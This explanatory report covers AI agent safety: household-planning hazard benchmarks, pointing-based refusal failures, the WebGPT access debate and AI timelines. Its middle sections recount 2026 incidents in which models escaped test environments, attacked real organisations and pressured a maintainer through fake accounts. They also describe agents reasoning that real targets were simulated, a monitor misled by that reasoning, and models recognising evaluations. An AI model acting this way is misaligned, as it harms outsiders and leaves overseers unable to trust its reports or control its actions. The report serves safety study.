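|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 93.4 | 35.8 | 67.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 82.3 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
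| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 83.1 | 25.1 | 43.2 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 55.6 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 31.3 | 30.6 |

When safety was not mentioned, more than 60 percent of the plans with which Gemini completed a task were unsafe. Better planners were not clearly safer. Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed only 30 percent of the tasks, but 37.4 percent of its plans avoided every hazard, the same share as Gemini's. This comparison favors the small model, because an agent that strays from its task may never reach the dangerous step. The result could also be read in Gemini's favor, since Gemini completed three times as many tasks with the same number of hazardous runs.

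Models avoid hazards less reliably than they recognise them partly because small error rates compound over a plan. Claude recognised 96.4 percent of unsafe actions. If it avoided each of 12 hazards with that probability, independently of the others, it would avoid all of them in 0.964¹² of cases, or about 64 percent. It actually avoided all hazards in 31 percent of its plans when its instructions didn't mention safety, and in 72 percent with guidelines, safe examples and self-review. The estimate is rough, since the two parts of the test contain different mixtures of hazards and an agent need not encounter all 12. But it suggests that much of the gap came from differences in instructions, since the models were told to look for hazards when they judged single actions.

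Gemini's problem, then, was largely that it didn't apply knowledge it already had. Guidelines and safe examples together more than doubled its rate of safe completion and left its overall completion rate almost unchanged, at 93.8 percent. Weaker models gained little from guidelines alone, and Qwen3-32B needed the examples. Self-review sometimes made plans safer but less likely to complete the task. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans, its overall completion rate fell from 79.8 to 60.9 percent.

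Farag and colleagues used a strict standard, under which leaving a cabinet open makes a plan unsafe. In 62 percent of the tasks that Gemini still finished unsafely after self-review, the only hazards were in how it left the home. More serious failures also remained. Across all nine models, the agents left 57 percent of the hazards they encountered unresolved, even with self-review and the other aids. In early trials, models did not improve significantly when they could observe the result of each action before planning the next, perhaps because they already had a full description of the home.

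### Refusing in words but not by pointing

The hazards in CAPSafe are accidents that a careful agent would avoid. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, also October 2026) studies requests whose purpose is harmful. Vision-language models take images as well as text, and many can answer by marking a point or a box on an image, which is what grounding means in computer vision. Other software can then click on the marked point, or a robot can reach for the marked object.

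The researchers wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms that differed only in the kind of answer they asked for. One request showed a fast conveyor belt and asked which object would roll off and injure a person nearby. A model refused to answer in words and explained that this was dangerous, but it drew a box around an object when asked to locate it.

All five models refused less often when they had to point. The table shows average refusal rates.

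| Kind of request | Answer in words | Answer by pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, such as finding a hidden place to inject drugs | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Stereotypes, such as picking out who in a photo uses drugs | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, but its refusal rate on requests involving physical danger fell from 86.0 percent when it answered in words to 39.6 percent when it answered by pointing. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning first, argued for refusing 64.5 percent of the requests about stereotypes but then marked someone in over 99 percent of cases. A language model judged all the answers and counted empty ones as refusals, so a model that couldn't find the target would have looked safer than it was.

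Telling the models to refuse harmful requests helped some of them. When the instruction also gave them dummy coordinates to use for refusing, Claude's rate of refusal by pointing rose to 73.2 percent in the physical danger category. VisionReasoner's rate stayed below 5 percent in every category, whatever the instruction.

Shayegani and colleagues then trained two of the models further. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on only 120 refusal examples, along with 1,400 harmless requests that the model should answer and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks to preserve its skill. The table shows the results, in percent, for the version that refuses in plain words.

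| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after | VisionReasoner-7B before | VisionReasoner-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by pointing, direct harm | 9.7 | 96.5 | 3.9 | 97.4 |
| Refusal by pointing, stereotypes | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.6 | 95.8 |
| Refusal by pointing, physical danger | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
| Refusal in words, physical danger | 45.7 | 79.9 | 20.1 | 89.0 |
| Success on ordinary pointing tasks | 65.5 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
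| Harmless questions refused on a separate test | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 |

The training made the models much safer, and they kept their skill at pointing. The improvement extended, though unevenly, to physical danger around robots, which the training requests did not cover. Qwen refused 97.2 percent of requests to endanger people, but only 59.0 percent of those that would damage the robot. The main drawback was that both models refused harmless questions more often.

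The form of the training examples strongly affected how often the model refused. When the researchers kept the ordinary pointing tasks but gave all the safety examples in words, Qwen refused more often in words on two of the three kinds of request. By pointing, however, it refused only 1.8 percent of requests for direct harm and none of those about stereotypes, less than before training. When all the safety examples involved pointing, refusals rose in both forms, but the model also refused 55.0 percent of the harmless questions on the separate test. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the first version had 20 refusals to learn from and the second had 100.

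### Whether safe conduct needs its own training

Better information about the surroundings can prevent accidents caused by an agent attempting something it can't do. A robot that can detect when a load is too heavy is less likely to drop it on someone. SayCan also produces a plan in plain words, with a score for each alternative, so an operator can see the next step before the arm moves and could add a rule to block it.

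Capability and safety changed separately in two studies, which is evidence against relying on grounding to make plans safer. In CAPSafe, models with a complete description of a home still made mostly unsafe plans until someone supplied safety guidance. In the pointing study, the model used the same skill for harmful requests before safety training but mostly did not afterwards. That training was close to ideal by the standard of Hendrycks and Mazeika, who look for gains in safety without gains in general capabilities, except that the model also refused more harmless questions.

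Grounding may also make harmful plans work better. Ahn and colleagues tested only harmless instructions, but SayCan's formula doesn't limit the benefit to those. The success estimates raised the share of correct plans by about a quarter, from 67 to 84 percent. If harmful plans gained in the same proportion, the 10 percent chance of success in the earlier worked example would rise to about 12.5 percent. Measuring this would require giving the same agent both harmless and harmful tasks, with and without information about its surroundings, which none of these four studies did.

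For strong models, safety instructions may partly replace training, as they did for Gemini in CAPSafe. But every company that deploys the model must remember to include them, and they did little for some of the smaller models. The pointing experiments suggest that developers should train and test refusals in whatever form an agent acts, which on real websites and networks includes clicks and commands as well as sentences.

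## Live access to the web and tools: the WebGPT dispute and the agent incidents of 2026

An agent on the internet acts on other people's computers, so its errors can affect people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. This risk was part of a 2022 dispute among safety researchers over whether OpenAI should have built WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. In 2026, several developers found that their agents had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents make it possible to check some of the arguments from 2022.

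### The case for and against connecting WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues discussed the risk in the WebGPT paper. Their browser did not let the model fill in forms. They noted that a model able to do so might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reward this even if no human demonstrator had done it. They thought WebGPT was far too weak to get around the browser's limits, but wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training. Reading can also do harm, because on badly built websites opening a link can log a user out or delete a file.

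Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, thought WebGPT was a mistake. Habryka described it as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Nakano and colleagues did try reinforcement learning, though their best model did not use it. Habryka objected that such training strongly rewards agency, the tendency to pursue a goal through a series of actions, in a place where many actions have lasting effects. Nobody can reset the internet after a bad attempt, which also makes supervision hard. Habryka did not think GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous, but expected the project's main effect to be that more people would copy it. Habryka wanted its developers to use strong safeguards and say clearly that such research would soon have to stop.

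Jacob Hilton, who led the project, had already answered part of this in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm, so a restriction would have to be severe to add much safety. A severe restriction would also make research much harder. Hilton preferred to assess the risks before each project, monitor the model and learn from problems while the stakes were low. But he thought there might be a line at training models on tasks that require real side effects, and advised careful thought before anyone crossed it.

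Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from the first part of this argument. If a capable model can do great harm with only slight access, developers should restrict access a lot, even if that greatly hinders research. Habryka also thought partial restrictions were useful, because they make it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. On this view, some of what a model learns through grounding makes it more dangerous.

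Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, had advised the WebGPT team early on that the risks were small. He thought most of the danger comes from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, or that only pretend to share people's aims, and that making models smarter brings both closer. He argued that if a company can get the same useful work from a weaker model with a browser or a stronger model without one, it should choose the weaker model. He also considered isolating a smart model with bad aims unstable, because a single leak could be catastrophic. He compared banning browsing to requiring that all knives be plastic, which does little about an AI that would stab its owner if it could.

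Christiano also expected people to learn from early failures. If a successor to WebGPT cheated to earn its rewards, the example would reduce risk considerably while doing almost no direct harm. This argument depended on the stakes being low, and Christiano would have judged differently if WebGPT had caused more than about 0.1 percent of the risk from OpenAI's work.

All three thought WebGPT itself was fairly harmless. They disagreed about whether later danger would depend more on what a model can access or on its capabilities and goals.

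### Agents in real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer assessment of why the models had done it.

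All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is usual in such tests.

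Anthropic is most worried by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after it recognised the company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work, and the model went on to break into a stranger's machine.

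The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar case in July. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. This time AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had also switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks. The missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the model, but not why it targeted strangers when its task concerned a simulated network.

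In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during other evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### The 2022 arguments after the incidents

Habryka was right that agents on the internet would have side effects that their developers could not undo by ending the test. Some evidence also supports the worry about rewarding agency. Anthropic gave a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack to a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards. It reports that the variant attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models attacked in any. But the variant's willingness to cheat is enough to explain this result, and a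 developer can reward a model for getting around obstacles without connecting it to any outside system.

Keeping training off the internet may even have contributed to the incidents. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may have inclined its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket without clear permission, reasoning, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. A model that learns to disregard harm in simulations may also disregard it in real settings.

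The evidence on Christiano's position is mixed. More capable models did not always behave worse. In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Opus 4.7 took at least one severely harmful action in 22 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 82 percent, and the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. But these figures concern ordinary recklessness, and Christiano was mainly worried about catastrophe. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which supports Christiano and Hilton's view that isolation protects less as models improve. But Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Ordinary isolation was therefore still worth having in 2026, even if it won't contain every model.

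Hilton drew the line at tasks that require real side effects, which would not have covered the Anthropic cases because those exercises were not supposed to require any. A read-only connection, like the one WebGPT's browser had, would have prevented Mythos 5 from publishing its package. It is better to base a restriction on whether a model can act or only read than on the stated purpose of its task, because the model can depart from that purpose.

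Anthropic did learn from the failures, as Christiano had predicted, but slowly. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, and Anthropic found it in August. The search began only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Developers can't learn much from early failures until someone looks for them, and in these cases part of the harm fell on outsiders.

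Anthropic had prepared training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting this and stopping. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. It later trained a second copy from the same midpoint in training with more tasks of this kind, and scored both models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

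### What the models knew

In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the incidents, that the models had been misinformed, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment because, it said, the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the exercise. If that were the whole explanation, the incidents would be mistakes in the sense of DeepMind's safety plan, and better grounding would be the remedy.

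The main reason was an experiment on how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. Researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had identified only 1 percent as real in its written reasoning. It had treated 72 percent as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. Even so, the model clearly had the knowledge to interpret the signs correctly and mostly did not use it.

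The research model shows a milder form of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and interpreted 31 percent of its observations as evidence of a real internet. A separate copy, shown the same observations one at a time, interpreted 66 percent that way. When researchers later asked the model about this, it always admitted at least some bias.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as it went on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked it about this. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in about 15 percent, although the evidence had not become weaker. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27 percent compared with 13 percent)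 when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

That last result suggests that the model may not have been fully honest, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool gave some indication that the model represented those surroundings as real. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic treats this as a hint.

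### What changed their behavior

To test whether better information would have prevented the attack, Anthropic's researchers edited the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on publishing its package. They added technical signs that the system it had reached was real, then let the model continue. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent.

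A short formula shows what this means. Let *r* be the share of replays in which the model says the target may be real, *a* the rate at which it goes ahead in those replays, and *b* the rate at which it goes ahead in the others. Then:

rate of going ahead = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Raising *r* reduces harm only if *a* is lower than *b*. Suppose Mythos 5 had never gone ahead when it said the target might be real, so that *a* was 0. Then *b* would have to be 0.45/0.89, or about 0.51, to produce the original 45 percent. With the added evidence, the model would have gone ahead in 0.12 × 0.51 of replays, or about 6 percent. The observed rate did not fall, so what the model said about its surroundings had little to do with whether it went ahead.

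Much stronger information did work. When a line in the system's output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The table shows how other additions changed the share of replays in which each model kept going. The figures can't be compared between models, because the replays began at different points and the counts covered different actions.

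| Model | Information added | Kept going without it | Kept going with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were permitted, just before the next step | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Research model | A thought, written in by the researchers, that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
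| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to a case that grounding could fix. It identified the company as real in 89 percent of its answers. In 75 percent it also wrote that it had permission, usually because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the names matched. More proof that the company was real therefore changed nothing, but information about permission changed its behavior a great deal. After the notice, most of its remaining activity was reading pages rather than altering anything. But Opus 4.7 could have worked out on its own that it lacked permission. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged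 every time that it had none.

Timing also affected how well the reminders to Mythos 5 worked. The same sentence stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next step, and in 40 percent when three of the model's own steps came in between. An agent can have the right fact in its records and still fail to act on it, because its recent actions influence it more. Putting a fact into a model's input once, as a retrieval system does, may not be enough for a task of a thousand steps.

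Even the research model's decision to stop was partly luck. In replays from the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 52 percent chance of stopping within 130 actions (1 − 0.945¹³). If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. But when the instructions allowed the model to end a broken-down exercise without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its original target gone.

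### The AI Security Institute's replay

In its August report on its own incident, AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described simulated replications of the test that addressed this question.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. In some versions they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked in the same situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

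Anthropic and AISI studied different attacks and placed the information differently, which could be why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model. Anthropic put its statement directly before the next step, while AISI put the information in a summary of earlier events. A reminder lost more than half its effect after three steps, so placement may explain much of the difference, though that is a guess.

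Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model can discount ordinary evidence but still respond to a fact it can't easily explain away, so grounding would prevent some harm if the information were clear and well timed. But AISI's replay suggests that even a clear statement can fail, and that a model can answer a question about harm correctly without using that answer when it acts. Gemini had a similar gap between its answers and its actions in the household tests, but safety guidelines closed much of it. Mythos 5 had more reason to ignore the information, because the harmful step was its way of completing the task.

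One objection is that the replay was itself a simulation, so a model that didn't believe the summary's false claim that a real person was at risk was correct. But if Mythos 5 had seen through the test, it would be odd for it to answer, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also judged its stated reasons for thinking the targets were simulated to be invalid. According to The Indian Express, its invalid reasoning never led it to conclude that targets were real, though confusion alone should sometimes produce that error too. Errors that always favor finishing the task look more like motivated reasoning, in which a model accepts whatever argument lets it continue.

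### How far these cases generalise

Each of these experiments began with an instruction to attack something. Most agent work involves no such instruction, and Anthropic expects this kind of behavior to be unlikely in ordinary use. Of its public safeguards, the cyberattack filters would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth, and a separate check on risky agent actions would have blocked two of them.

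Mythos 5 was also unusually likely to begin the attack. Anthropic analyzed the AISI incident by restarting several models from the same point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The Mythos 5 results alone would therefore overstate how often current models do this.

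The problem extends beyond one model and one company. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from several providers. The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

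These coding tests show that some agents push past limits when a task is otherwise impossible. They don't show that an agent would knowingly harm a person to finish a spreadsheet, which is the finding from the AISI replay that matters most. To test that, researchers would have to tell an agent doing everyday work that its next step would hurt someone, and vary how clearly and how recently it had learned this. Until there is such evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that better information about its surroundings does not reliably restrain a model that single-mindedly pursues its task. How often agents behave this way outside cybersecurity tests is much less certain.

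The biased reasoning also affected oversight. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records for dangerous behavior, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. By contrast, the actions alone did not reveal the research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written down the harm it noticed. An overseer therefore needs its own access to facts about the environment instead of relying only on the agent it is watching.

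### Models that recognise tests

A model that understands its situation well can also work out when it is being tested. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, testers can no longer assume that a model mistakes a test for real life, though considering the possibility does not mean the model acted on it.

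This can distort results in either direction. Suppose a model recognises 96 percent of tests and always behaves well in them, but does harm in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real. Tests would measure a harm rate of 0.8 percent (4 percent of 20 percent), making the model look far safer than it is. Suppose another model never does harm when it thinks people are at risk, but treats harm in a simulation as acceptable and does it half the time. At the same recognition rate, tests would measure 48 percent, making the model look far more dangerous than it is. These numbers are invented, but both patterns are plausible.

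Anthropic's simulated exercises may contain some of the second pattern. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 is. The first pattern is central to a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ over whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the AISI incident because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

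Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. The incidents are a good reason to do this, because the same claim appeared in Mythos 5's output when it was false. Good behavior deserves less weight when a model treats the situation as a possible test, because it doesn't show how the model would behave otherwise.

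Testers could use real websites to make their exercises harder for models to recognise, but that is how outsiders were attacked. When Anthropic suspended live access in October, it made its evaluations safer for outsiders but probably easier for its models to identify as tests. The alternative is to monitor agents during real work, where a model that assumes it is being tested is wrong. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. This finds problems only after an agent has begun to act on something real, so it depends on monitors that can intervene quickly and that the model's own account of events can't mislead.

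## Whether grounding research speeds up AI development and deployment

Grounding research could make the dangers of advanced AI arrive sooner in three ways. Its techniques may help developers build more capable systems. More accurate products may earn more money and attract investment to the whole field. People may also give more work to a system they trust, even if it is no more capable than before.

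Safety researchers discuss the first two in terms of "timelines", meaning how long it will take to develop AI that can do most of what people can do. Shorter timelines leave less time to make such systems safe.

### What WebGPT added

The 2022 dispute over WebGPT was partly about timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI will arrive. Oliver Habryka said WebGPT was some of the most timeline-shortening work he had seen. He estimated that the average OpenAI researcher shortened timelines about 10 times as much as the average DeepMind researcher, and perhaps 100 times as much as one at most other AI research organisations, such as Facebook's. He thought WebGPT was worse than most of OpenAI's work because it moved the field toward agents, which would become dangerous earlier and be harder to align. He also thought it could greatly increase the profits from AI.

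Paul Christiano replied that almost all acceleration comes from building more powerful models or from products that bring in money, hype and further investment. WebGPT was neither a larger model nor a product. Christiano also thought that powerful systems would not go unused for long.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much of the risk from OpenAI's work came from WebGPT. Christiano put its share below 0.1 percent. Habryka thought 1 percent was more reasonable, because the project occupied 4 to 5 percent of the research staff and seemed close to commercial use. Christiano answered that he had counted only direct risk. If he included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, his estimate would move toward the project's share of OpenAI's activities. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether to blame a research project for the investment it attracts.

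Facebook's work is the best evidence on whether someone else would have developed the technique. In July 2021, about five months before WebGPT, *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) described a chatbot that turns the conversation into a search query and writes its reply from the results. It did better than chatbots that had no outside information or could only search a stored collection. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) announced an open-source version the same month.

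One participant in the WebGPT discussion took this as evidence that OpenAI was following the field. Another objected that Facebook's system only added documents to the model's input, while WebGPT could start new searches and follow links. Chatbots that answer from search results were coming anyway, but Facebook's work is weaker evidence of when someone else would have built a model that chooses which links to follow. Even so, Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT mostly from existing parts and concentrated on training the model to use them well.

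Web access alone evidently did not set off the boom in AI investment. By August 2022, Meta had put a chatbot with internet access and 175 billion parameters on a public web page. The boom began about three months later with ChatGPT, which could not search the web when it was released.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-documented parallel is an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well with a reward model like WebGPT's. Christiano helped develop RLHF as a step toward supervising more advanced AI, and defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

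Christiano argued that safety research should contribute only a little to AI progress as a side effect, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress over that period by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which fits his estimate that he had shortened timelines by "a few days".

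Habryka found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed that effect mostly to RLHF.

Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was designed for conversation and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved. People would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so he did not think it reasonable to assume the $10 billion would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

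The gap narrowed when they compared assumptions. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have lengthened timelines by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected the new money to go more directly toward advanced AI and saw some chance of a much fiercer race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF shortened timelines by at least four to eight weeks. Both also worried about more companies entering the field, a risk that an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

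Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided a rough test. It could search the web but became notorious for hostile replies. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka relied on that guess to argue that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. If the guess is right, the case also shows that access to sources did not make the chatbot a viable product. Users also tried to manipulate it by planting material for its searches to find.

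John Schulman, who co-authored the WebGPT paper and led the creation of ChatGPT, gave some support to each side in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thought outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But he thought one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough, and they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which is somewhat like reinforcement learning.

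### Where the parallel fails

Grounding research is easier to replace than early work on RLHF. Habryka pointed out that before ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused labs with their own RLHF systems were OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic employed many of the same people. By contrast, Facebook and Google were connecting chatbots to search at about the same time as OpenAI.

Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that it makes models more useful without increasing the capabilities most directly relevant to risk. That argument may apply to citations, but not to tools that let an agent act on other people's computers. ChatGPT also launched without search, so the $10 billion figure can't be used as an estimate of search's value.

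But WebGPT did lead to ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that after WebGPT it was clear the next version should be conversational, because people want to ask follow-up questions. The team built it on GPT-3.5 and included browsing, but later gave browsing less emphasis because the model could already answer so many questions without it. So Habryka was right that the project would have large commercial consequences, though they came mainly from the conversational format and a better model.

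Other kinds of grounding may have contributed more. Schulman recalled that the chat models were better at recognising their limits. Another OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, released shortly before ChatGPT, was good at poetry but weaker on facts and on recognising its limits. Calibration may be a better target for safety research than accuracy, but it can also help sell a product.

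### The overhang argument

Some researchers deny that slower progress is safer. They argue that if developers avoided making AI useful for several years while chips kept getting cheaper, unused computing capacity would build up, which is called an overhang. Whoever then built a capable system could scale it up or run many copies at once, and society would have little time to adapt.

Christiano applies this to RLHF, arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. He would prefer the first systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he concludes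 that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

A commenter on *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* offers a simple comparison. Safety researchers could have ten years before advanced AI arrives, but see the kind of AI it will be built from only in the last two. Or they could have six years and see it throughout. If a year with the right kind of AI is worth *w* years without it, then:

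slow path = 8 + 2*w*

fast path = 6*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 2, so the fast path is better if seeing the right kind of AI more than doubles what researchers can learn in a year.

Another commenter objects that this assumes faster research makes progress more gradual. If it instead brings everything forward by four years, safety researchers lose four years of work, and the fast path is worth only 4 + 2*w*, which is worse than 8 + 2*w* whatever the value of *w*. This commenter thinks the hardware for advanced AI already exists and that capabilities research is the main bottleneck.

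Companies have also used the argument as a reason to move quickly. According to Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". As the title suggests, his plan to make many more chips works against that reasoning. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead for this reason suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align the resulting systems.

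Christiano does not think the argument justifies acceleration in general. He judged that reducing the overhang in OpenAI's early years had probably done more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But he thought other harms from faster progress were larger still, including less time for the safety community to grow.

For grounding, the overhang (capability that developers could add quickly but have not) is mostly in tools. Training a strong model is expensive, but connecting a finished one to a search engine is fairly cheap, so a company that has held back on tools can add them quickly. This is a reason to study tool use while models are weak. It is a weaker reason to sell tools widely, because the revenue can pay for more chips and larger models.

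### Hilton's replies

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, WebGPT's leader, Jacob Hilton, had addressed both replaceability and investment. He accepted that others might do similar work anyway, which would reduce its value as safety research. But he did not expect that a version of WebGPT built purely for capabilities would have focused nearly as much on human feedback, and he thought researchers outside the alignment community were unlikely to start working on negligent falsehoods soon.

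A commenter on *Quick thoughts on scalable oversight super human feedback* argues instead that capabilities researchers will "relentlessly maximize vanilla accuracy" without help, so safety researchers should work on something else.

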